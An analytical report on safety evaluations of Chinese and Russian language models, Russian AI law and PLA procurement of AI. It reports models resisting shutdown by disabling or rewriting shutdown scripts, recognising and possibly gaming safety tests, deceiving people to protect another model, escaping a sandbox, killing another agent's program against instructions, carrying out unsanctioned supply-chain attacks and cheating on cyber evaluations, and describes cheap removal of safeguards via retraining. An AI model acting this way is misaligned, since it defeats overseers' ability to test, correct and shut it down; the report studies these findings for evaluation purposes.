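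In May 2026, the first-quarter update from Concordia AI's monitoring platform found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so changes in the tests or the formula may account for some of the increase. The platform also covers non-Chinese models, so the August results are weak evidence about Chinese safety training in particular. The May finding is more useful here because it separates misuse from loss of control.

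The table below summarises the main misuse tests. A dash means that the published summary or news report gives no number.

| Tester and date | Model and access | Size of test | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, downloaded | – | answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak | 8% |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, downloaded | 30 requests, 10 exploit tasks | refused most requests but no exploit tasks | refused more biology questions |
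| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, outside host | 70 tasks, 5 attempts each | occasional refusals, overcome by repetition | ability only |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, before release of the weights | 41 exploit tasks, 10 network attacks | safeguards didn't prevent attempts | ability only, filters off |
| CAICT, July 2025 | 15 open-weight coding models | – | 11 rated medium or high risk | none |
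| Concordia AI, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, API | – | lost 40 to 65 points under jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol |

### Agents that avoid being shut down

In a typical shutdown test, an agent works on a simple task, such as a series of arithmetic problems, on a computer it can control. Partway through, it receives a message that the computer is about to shut down. The agent can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or disable the shutdown program and carry on.

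American models have failed this kind of test too. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 all sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often a model did so depended partly on how clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with roots at Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of runs when it was warned only that shutdown was imminent, and in 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

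Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public programming interface, so its results apply to the hosted service. It ran the tests from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released the new version only on 17 October, so the earlier tests presumably covered the older V4 models that Fangcun AI used for comparison. The new version did better than the older models in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools.

The 2 percent figure makes a fixed drive for self-preservation an unlikely explanation, because one sentence in the instructions shouldn't remove such a drive. More likely, training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and taught it too little about when to stop. That is still dangerous, because a grid operator might not think to tell a maintenance agent that it may be switched off, and would learn of its resistance only when trying to shut it down.

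In a separate long task, V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though it had been clearly instructed not to interfere with that program.

Concordia AI ran its own shutdown test on V4 Pro, a larger DeepSeek model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. It showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

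Fangcun AI and Concordia AI tested different models in different ways, so their similar figures of 39 and 40 percent don't confirm each other. Fangcun AI varied the instructions, while Concordia AI varied the guardrails around the model. A user who downloads the weights can still add a sentence that allows shutdown, but loses the guardrails on the developer's service. Together, the results don't show that guardrails cut shutdown resistance to 2 percent.

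Neither group's published summary gives the number of runs behind these percentages. If Fangcun AI used 100 runs for each instruction, its 2 percent would mean two runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent. That uncertainty is tolerable in a comparison with 39 percent, but it matters much more to someone deciding whether to let the model run critical equipment.

### Models that recognise a test

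Both Chinese groups warn that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This weakens shutdown tests in particular because their scenarios tend to look artificial. For example, an agent may be asked to do arithmetic and then told that its computer is about to switch off, which would be unusual in real work.

In June 2026, Neo Research measured evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It used a test originally developed by Anthropic, which places a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or its continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

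| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic (US) | nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The Next Web goes further than Chow and writes that the models changed their behaviour when they recognised the test. V4 Pro did note in its written reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional, but a model can notice this and still act as it otherwise would. Clement Neo, the lab's founder, told Chow more cautiously that awareness could allow models to game safety tests.

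Neo Research attributed V4 Pro's low score of 17 percent to weaker reasoning, not greater honesty. By November, Concordia AI had found that the August version of the same model often showed evaluation awareness on some standard tests, including one for shutdown resistance. The two groups used different methods, so their results don't prove that evaluation awareness rose, but they fit the pattern that more capable models recognise more tests.

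A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If a model recognises the test in 60 percent of runs, and disables the shutdown program in 10 percent of those runs but 40 percent of the others, testers will measure a rate of 22 percent when the real-world rate would be 40 percent. But a model might also treat an obviously fictional scenario as a puzzle and disable the program because nothing real is at stake, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. The published figures for DeepSeek don't show which effect is larger.

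Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, reports that Kimi K3 recognised tests almost every time, even when it behaved well. It also found that K3's scores for misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations. Anzen Research has published its logs, so others can check these findings, but they should carry less weight until someone does. If the difference between configurations holds up, a single percentage for K3's behaviour would mean very little without a description of the configuration.

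### Faults that American models share

Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven AI models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. The seven included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven acted to protect the other model. Their methods included deceiving people and disabling the shutdown.

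Kimi K3 also broke out of a UK AISI sandbox, according to the American security firm Frontier Security. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes in the preceding weeks. Some of the American models went on to hack outside organisations, including Hugging Face, but K3 didn't try to.

It is unclear whether anyone had asked K3 to escape. UK AISI has published a benchmark that tests this skill, and a model that escapes when asked to has shown hacking ability without disobeying anyone. Frontier Security concluded that K3 lacks guardrails and makes a very good hacking model, which is a point about misuse. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Moonshot's model acts against its operator's wishes.

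UK AISI has documented more serious misconduct by American models. In a September 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. During one of the institute's cyber tests, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. It has also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

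These findings do not show that American models behave worse as agents, since American models are more capable, and so can do more damage when they go wrong, and British and American testers study them more closely. The findings do count against the idea that American companies have solved the problem and Chinese companies have ignored it. Developers have well-tested ways of making a model refuse a malicious question, and can add a filter as a backup, but they have no equally dependable way to stop an agent from breaking a rule while doing legitimate work.

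### Testers' interests and changing models

Every tester has some interest in the outcome. CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI. Concordia AI says that it agreed its fee in advance and that DeepSeek couldn't review, revise or veto the findings. Those terms protect the report from direct interference, though Concordia AI may still hope for more work from DeepSeek. It did report the 40 percent shutdown figure and the large losses under jailbreaks, which suggests that it didn't hide bad results to win that work.

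Fangcun AI took no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. But Stan reports that in November it worked with one of DeepSeek's competitors, Tencent, to test the Hy4 model before release. This isn't a reason to dismiss Fangcun AI's findings, which included improvements as well as faults.

Groups with opposing interests agree, which is more persuasive than any one group's claim to be independent. CAISI, a critic of Chinese AI, found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. Concordia AI, working for DeepSeek, found that skilled attackers could still get round V4 Pro's safeguards. UK AISI and FAR.AI had found weaknesses in the April version of the same model.

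R1-0528 and the coding models CAICT tested date from 2025, so they are poor guides to what DeepSeek and Alibaba train today. V4 Pro improved substantially between its April and August versions, so even UK AISI's July findings are partly out of date, except for companies that still run the April download.

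## What is known about Russian models

Sber and Yandex, the two main Russian developers, publish far less about safety training than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Sber has described part of the training of its 2025 models, along with what it calls a "censorship filter" on its service. Several other Russian models were built from Chinese ones and may still refuse some of the same requests. Outside researchers have measured how often Russian chatbots decline political questions, which is evidence about content control but doesn't show whether a model would help attack a power grid.

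### Sber and Yandex in 2026

Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026. It is free to users of the GigaChat assistant, and developers can use it as open source in their own services, according to *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (Ведомости, 2026). On 26 November Sber launched GigaChat 4 and a smaller model, GigaChat 4 37B, according to *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (Ведомости, 2026).

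Петрова (2026) writes in *Сбер изменил архитектуру языковой модели GigaChat* that GigaChat 4 can plan a series of actions and call outside tools. Сергеева (2026) reports in *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* that it can also work for hours without user intervention. An agent like this has more opportunity than a chatbot to break a rule or resist being switched off.

Yandex introduced Alice AI LLM in October 2025. In November 2026 it published the weights of a newer model, which Yandex's Alice AI team (2026) describes in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. Yandex trained this one from scratch in about six months. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each fragment of text, so it takes little computing power to run.

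The new Yandex model is strong for its size. On WikiWebFacts, a test of Russian-language facts that Yandex wrote, it scored 86.5 percent, compared with 83.2 for the base version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. On TriviaQA, an English test that Yandex didn't write, it scored 79.0 percent, compared with 89.4 for the DeepSeek model. V4 Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and even its successor ranked far below the leading American models on Artificial Analysis' index. Yandex is probably level with some good Chinese open-weight models and well behind the frontier.

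Other comparisons give similar results. In May 2026 Yandex said that its Alice AI LLM Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 56 percent of business tasks, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). That is only slightly better than even against one of OpenAI's small models. GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks in tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Those tests predate GigaChat 4, for which there is little independent evidence yet.

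### Russian models with Chinese origins

A company can avoid most of the cost of pre-training by downloading someone else's weights and training them further. Novaya Gazeta Europe concluded that all the main Russian models it tested, except GigaChat, were built on Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sber | from scratch, with a design inspired by DeepSeek V3 |
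| Alice AI LLM (2025) | Yandex | Qwen3-235B |
| AliceAI-Foundation (2026) | Yandex | from scratch |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Qwen2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online shop | a Qwen model |

In documentation quoted by bne IntelliNews, Yandex says that starting from Qwen's weights made a full training cycle about ten times shorter than starting from random weights. Some Russian models are based on Western ones too, such as Zero-Mistral-Small-24B, an adaptation of a model from the French company Mistral.

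The version a Russian developer downloads determines what it inherits. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, comes with its knowledge and any gaps the original developer created by filtering the training text. It refuses few requests because it never learned to refuse many. Yandex built one earlier model on a Qwen version with "base" in its name, so it had to add nearly all the safety training itself.

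A model built from a post-trained model starts with that model's refusals. Yandex says it built Alice AI LLM from Qwen3-235B-A22B, and Alibaba leaves "Base" out of the names of Qwen3 models it has already post-trained. Alice AI LLM therefore probably started with Alibaba's refusals, and so did T-Pro 2.0.

It is much less clear how many of the refusals survived Yandex's own training. The company continued pre-training Alice AI LLM on several trillion tokens (fragments of text), with an emphasis on Russian. Ordinary text contains few refusals, so this kind of training tends to weaken them. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training, even on harmless examples, could make a chatbot more willing to answer harmful requests.

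Suppose the original Qwen model refuses the grid request 90 times out of 100. After Yandex's extra pre-training it refuses 30 times, and after Yandex's own post-training it refuses 85 times. A tester who sees only the finished model might conclude that Yandex had kept Alibaba's safety training almost intact, when most of the refusals came from Yandex's post-training. Only Yandex can check this, because only Yandex has the intermediate version. The check matters less if the finished model refuses much less often than the original, because then the adaptation clearly weakened the safety training.

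The Russian developer can also inherit content controls. If Alibaba trained a model to avoid discussing the events of 1989 in Beijing, a Russian assistant built on it may avoid them too, even if its developer never chose that. The developer can also inherit weaknesses, such as the unsafe answers Alibaba found in Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model in the same family.

Yandex has moved to a model trained from scratch, which does not directly inherit safety training from another model. The company now has to do that training itself, unless the model picks up refusals from AI-written text in its training data.

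### What the developers publish about safety

*GigaChat Family* (2025), by the GigaChat team at SaluteDevices, a Sber company, is the most detailed Russian account. The paper describes how the team removed duplicates from the pre-training text, selected educational and informative pages, and filtered out low-quality computer code. These filters improve the model's abilities. The main text describes no filters for dangerous material such as attack code.

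Safety training began in post-training, when professional "AI trainers" wrote and rated example conversations. Their criteria included safety, accuracy, following instructions and awareness of context. They then chose the best answers from several versions of the model. The paper divides the roughly 250,000 training items into nine categories. General knowledge makes up 34 percent, and science and the use of software tools make up 16 percent each. None of the categories is specifically for refusals. Some of the chats may contain them, but unlike DeepSeek's report on R1, the paper doesn't give the number of safety examples.

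Sber trained one of its open models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. The standard version minimises the loss

L = −ln σ(β ln r₁ − β ln r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here r₁ is the probability of the better answer divided by its probability before this training, r₂ is the same ratio for the worse answer, and β is a constant.

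Suppose the model responds to the grid request with a refusal, the better answer, 20 percent of the time and with a particular set of instructions, the worse answer, 40 percent of the time. Training reduces these to 10 and 5 percent. Then r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.125, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. By this measure the model has improved, but it now refuses half as often, and the other 85 percent of its answers could include different instructions for the same attack.

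Sber's engineers write that DPO concentrates on widening the gap between good and bad answers and can make the model unstable and more likely to invent facts. They changed the formula to put more weight on making good answers more likely. Their stated aim was accuracy, but the change would also make refusals more reliable if the training pairs included refusals.

The paper's main safety result comes from ruHHH, a Russian test in which a model picks the more honest, helpful or harmless of two answers.

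| Model | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 (open, with DPO) | 79.3% |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct (open) | 75.9% |
| GigaChat-A3B-base (open, no post-training) | 55.2% |

Sber's best model, GigaChat 2 MAX, slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude, but these percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 58, so GigaChat would have answered 55 questions correctly and Claude 54. DPO added two correct answers. The base model scored close to chance, and the post-trained models scored far enough above it to show that post-training taught GigaChat something about harm.

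In ruHHH, the model only has to choose between two answers, so the test has the same weakness as the multiple-choice test that Z.ai used for GLM-4.5.

Sber also reports that GigaChat 2 MAX scored 83 percent on CyberMetric, a set of questions that tests knowledge of cybersecurity. A dangerous-capability evaluation would instead give the model hacking tools and a target, and check whether it broke in.

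The paper's ethics statement says that the GigaChat API, through which other companies' software uses the models, includes a "censorship filter" against inappropriate content. It also lists involvement in censorship among the misuses that the research shouldn't support. The filter is part of the API service, so it doesn't come with the three open models, which anyone may retrain under the MIT licence.

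According to Yandex's 2026 report, the Alice AI team evaluates each pre-training experiment on factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, academic exams and long documents. The version Yandex published is a base model, taken after a final training stage on reasoning and agent tasks, so a company that downloads it has to add refusal training itself.

Yandex probably added little risk by publishing a base model, because Alibaba and DeepSeek had already published base models of similar ability, though Yandex's may have offered attackers better Russian. Developers elsewhere also routinely release base models. The decision is weak evidence about how Yandex trains the Alice assistant, which is a separate product.

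### Which political questions Russian chatbots refuse

Researchers at Ghent University in Belgium have published the most useful outside test of Russian models, in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025). They gave 14 models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, soldiers and political scientists. They prompted each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

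This produced 156,486 responses. About 3.3 percent, or roughly 5,200, were refusals. Another 8.8 percent didn't match the person's Wikipedia entry, and the researchers treated these as hallucinations.

They sorted the refusals by their likely origin:

- **Error refusals:** the service returns an error message because moderation blocked the request or the answer.
- **Canned refusals:** the same sentence appears word for word in response to many different names.
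- **Generated refusals:** the model declines in its own words, as judged by a second model that compares the answer with Wikipedia.

The first two usually come from a filter, while generated refusals probably come from training. If a chatbot returns the same sentence for 200 different politicians, a filter has most likely replaced the model's answers, because a language model normally varies its wording. If the wording of the refusals varies slightly each time, they are probably in the model's weights and would remain in a downloaded copy.

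| Model | When it refused most | Kinds of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat (Sber) | in Russian, about Russian-born people | canned and generated |
| YandexGPT (Yandex) | in Russian and Spanish, about Russian-born people | canned, and many generated |
| DeepSeek | in Arabic, about Chinese people | errors and generated |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | in Arabic, about Chinese people | many generated |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu) | no clear pattern | generated, rarely canned |
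| Gemini (Google), default filters | about people from the US and other developed countries | many errors, some generated |
| Mistral (France) | in Arabic | many generated |
| Claude and GPT-4o (US) | in Chinese | generated |

The two Russian models refused political questions unusually often. Among the Western models, Gemini with its default filters refused most, followed by Mistral, so such refusals are not unique to models from authoritarian states. But the Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, as one would expect if their developers were worried about Russian law or officials.

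GigaChat's canned replies suggest that it uses a filter, and Sber acknowledges in its own paper that it has one. YandexGPT seems to have combined a filter with trained refusals. When asked about Hunter Biden, the former American president's son, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page.

Not every refusal was political. The researchers counted "I don't know" answers about a person as refusals, though the model may have lacked the information. They point out that a model that gives such answers about some people but makes things up about others may still have learned to be more careful with certain names.

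Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. They counted an omission as "soft censorship" if at least 80 percent of the models mentioned the missing point, for example that a politician had committed a particular crime. YandexGPT, Wenxiaoyan and Claude left out the most. Their answers were also the shortest, on average less than half as long as GigaChat's, so some of the omissions may reflect brevity. The panel of models used to decide what should be mentioned was mostly Western, which could make Russian and Chinese models look worse.

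The study used a preview of GigaChat Max and YandexGPT 4 Lite. Both companies have since replaced these models, and Yandex has twice changed the weights it builds on, first to Qwen and then to its own. The exact pattern the study found may have changed too, although the Russian laws that give developers a reason to avoid certain topics have not become milder.

### A law on sovereign models and traditional values

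On 26 July 2026, Vladimir Putin signed a law that the law firm Pepeliaev Group describes as Russia's first dedicated to AI (*The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI*, 2026). The original bill covered the whole AI market, but the final law deals with large general-purpose models of at least a billion parameters. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as mainly an incentive for developers.

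The law creates two kinds of approved model (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). A "sovereign" model must be entirely the work of a Russian developer. A "national" model may contain openly licensed foreign parts, so a Russian company could build one from Qwen. Both must process and store users' data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.

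Both must also comply with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists those values, which include patriotism, a strong family, service to the fatherland and historical memory. The government sets the procedure for checking a model against them. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first detailed rules under the law in autumn 2026.

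China requires a review before a chatbot opens to the public, whereas the Russian check applies only to developers that want one of the two labels. Label holders can receive state support, and the government may reserve some uses for approved models. *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации»* (2026), a post on the forum Linux.org.ru, quotes a provision of the law that also lets developers train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works without infringing copyright, if the works are publicly accessible or were obtained lawfully.

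The procedure will determine how much the values check affects training. If officials also test the model's unfiltered answers, a filter alone won't be enough to pass, as under the Chinese standard. A national model built on Qwen could then carry content controls from both the Chinese and Russian governments.

Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the security software company InfoWatch, criticised the bill for "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and said it lacked safeguards on trustworthiness. She also said it would cement the dominance of Sber and Yandex. InfoWatch would benefit from stricter rules, but her point about security fits the published summaries, which give far more space to ownership, data and state support than to misuse.

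*Sovereign Intelligence*, an article from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes the law as a way to turn AI into a tool of state ideology and propaganda. The organisation supports Ukraine in its war with Russia, but the law's values requirement gives the argument some basis. The law can't explain the refusals in the Ghent study, which took place more than a year earlier. Russia's older laws on speech, such as the 2022 penalties for "false information" about the army, are a more likely cause.

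The power to reserve uses for approved models takes effect on 1 March 2027, with a transition period until September 2032 for systems already running. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems, and the post on Linux.org.ru predicts that the restrictions will extend to critical infrastructure. If they do, a Russian grid operator might have to give up a foreign model that outsiders have tested extensively and use a Russian one whose test results are private. This would protect the operator against a foreign supplier cutting off access, but it would make the grid safer overall only if the Russian model were at least as reliable.

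### Voluntary codes and research on trusted AI

Sber, Yandex and other companies signed a national code of AI ethics in October 2021. The code addresses loss of control directly, unlike the 2026 law's values check. Its section on recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves itself) encourages signatories to cooperate in identifying threats from general AI systems and says the state should control the use of such systems. The code is voluntary and sets no tests or thresholds. In 2024 Russian companies added a voluntary declaration on the responsible development and use of generative AI.

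The state also supports research on "trusted" AI. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has had a research centre on the subject since 2021. The centre mainly studies poisoned training data, inputs designed to fool a model and flaws in machine-learning software. This work helps protect AI systems from attackers but does much less to prevent misuse or loss of control.

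No Russian company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't grade Sber or Yandex. The tests of Chinese models by CAISI, UK AISI and Concordia AI didn't cover Russian ones. This is understandable, since testers with limited time choose the most capable or most widely used models.

Sber and Yandex may test their models without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did. Sber is a bank, so it has a commercial reason to check what its agents might do with customers' accounts. Outsiders could also test GigaChat 3.5 Ultra themselves, because it is open source. They could run it without Sber's filter, ask for help with the grid attack in Russian and English, and then give it a long task and try to shut it down.

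## Military systems in China and Russia

The Chinese and Russian armed forces publish very little about how they make AI models safe. Procurement notices show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, wants DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models for work ranging from medical records to cyberattack practice. The notices seldom show what the PLA has put into service. Chinese military writers worry about unreliable AI and ask for more testing. Most of the evidence on Russia comes from drones that Ukraine has captured, which contain narrow targeting software, not language models.

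### Why tests of civilian models may not apply

China's rules for public chatbots don't cover models that the military uses internally. Some military tasks also require the help that misuse safeguards are meant to block. For example, a cyber unit rehearsing an attack on a power grid needs a model that will discuss one. The unit could describe the attack as an exercise, which might be enough for a model like GLM-5.2, or retrain a downloaded copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model at a few thousand dollars in computing. A commercial model's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how a military copy would behave.

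Retraining may leave other faults in place, such as the shutdown resistance that testers found in DeepSeek's models, and it can create new ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A military developer might get a better-behaved model by presenting attacks as authorised work. It isn't publicly known whether PLA engineers take this into account.

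Many military AI systems have no built-in refusals for a military to remove. A program that finds ships in radar images produces a label and a confidence score, and it is safe if it makes few errors and an operator can overrule it. A language model can also generate false information, misinterpret an order or follow instructions hidden in a captured document.

### ChatBIT and other models built on Llama

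ChatBIT, the best-known Chinese military language model, is based on an American one. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built it from Meta's Llama 2 13B. Llama's licence forbids military use and Meta called this use unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop someone who already had the weights.

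*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how Chinese military researchers adapt Llama. A common way to adapt a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It can also be used to remove refusals. One layer of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model contains tables of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, or about 26 million each. LoRA can adjust such a table with the product of two smaller ones, 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, which together contain about 82,000 numbers. A small team can do this because it trains only 0.3 percent as many numbers.

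ChatBIT's developers may not have had many refusals to remove from the Llama model they started with. Cheung does not make clear whether that model was Llama 1 or Llama 2. Meta released Llama 1 only as a pre-trained model, while Llama 2 also came in a chat version with safety training.

The researchers tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on military questions and scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE. ChatBIT scored higher, but both measures mainly count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "the ship is not hostile" and the model writes "the ship is hostile", the answer scores 80 percent on the simplest version of ROUGE because it contains four of the five reference words. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an officer could rely on the answer.

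Two state-owned arms makers also experimented with Llama 2, though neither experiment amounts to a fielded weapon. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while smaller programs made the rapid adjustments. In simulation, the combination earned 25 to 31 percent more reward than before. Researchers at Norinco explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in exercises.

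### What the PLA has asked for

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese models took over this role. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models over a six-month period. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny share of its purchasing.

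Later requests name more developers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the notices in the House report. McFaul and Bresnick describe others in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

| Project | Model | What the record establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama 13B | built and tested |
| Radar jamming at AVIC, 2024 | Llama 2 | tested in simulation |
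| Assistant on a military office network, October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM | requested |
| Aircraft design at an AVIC institute, 2025 | DeepSeek | in use, according to a senior engineer |
| Translation, flight-path and image analysis, August 2025 | DeepSeek | requested |
| Control of a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | requested |
| "Psychological attack" and propaganda | DeepSeek | requested |
| Servers for a command information system, January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | requested |
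| Software and agents on an isolated network, May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | proposed, with a request for comments |
| Medical records and clinical decisions, July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | requested |

The PLA has also asked for a cyber range (a practice network) on which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick date this request to March 2025, while IANS reports a notice of 10 July with the same wording, so these may be one project or two. The House committees found no case of the military using DeepSeek in a live operation.

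McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is deploying commercial models, but acknowledge that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The more cautious statement is better because neither a procurement request nor a contract award shows that the software worked or that officers used it. A request shows that a unit wanted something and had a budget for it, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it.

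Contractors often adapt DeepSeek's models for military use. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, and that one of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a computer company in Shanxi. For military AI as a whole, state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties still lead, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Because contractors can download the open weights, DeepSeek may not know what changes they make or whether they test the result, and its own release policy can't bind them.

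Z.ai may have a closer relationship with the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Chinese military researchers also distil American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 80 papers and patents. One PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit couldn't put classified material into a foreign model, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards.

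### Targeting software without a language model

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the broadest study of PLA requests, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The requests go well beyond chatbots, and many concern programs that combine sensor data to find ships, submarines or camouflaged soldiers. One is for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over distances greater than 200 miles. The study found no requests for major weapons systems.

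Chinese researchers have built some narrow systems of this kind. A team at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that it could support navigation and targeting even if communications were cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware during simulated operations at sea. The AsiaOne report calls both distillation, which here means making a vision model smaller and has no bearing on whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

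A single military vehicle can combine a language model with other control software. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled a combat-support vehicle that reportedly ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. A language model might interpret its orders or plan its route, but avoiding a ditch at that speed almost certainly requires faster, narrower software. Testing DeepSeek's chatbot would therefore show little about the vehicle's ability to stop.

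Narrow systems are easier to specify. One security request in the study by Probasco and colleagues required cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, a limit an inspector could test. If the rate applied to each face, a camera network that checked a million faces a day would average less than one such error every ten days. A notice that calls for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" names a function but gives no acceptable error rate.

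### What Chinese military authors write about reliability

PLA researchers write fairly openly about the weaknesses of language models. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. V3 suits these vehicles better but reasons less well and sometimes produces unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Defence research institutes have also reported varying response times and results that they couldn't reliably reproduce on a stressed network.

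The institutes also complain that test samples are small. If a model makes no over-aggressive assignments in 20 trials, its true rate of making them could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without one. The trials would also have to resemble combat, where an opponent deliberately supplies misleading data.

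Other Chinese analysts fear that "black-box" decisions could weaken human oversight and make it hard to assign responsibility for a lethal mistake. The decision aids the PLA has requested could weaken oversight further. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees such systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. An officer who needs the software because he lacks experience is also less likely to notice when it is wrong, so requiring his approval adds less protection than it appears to.

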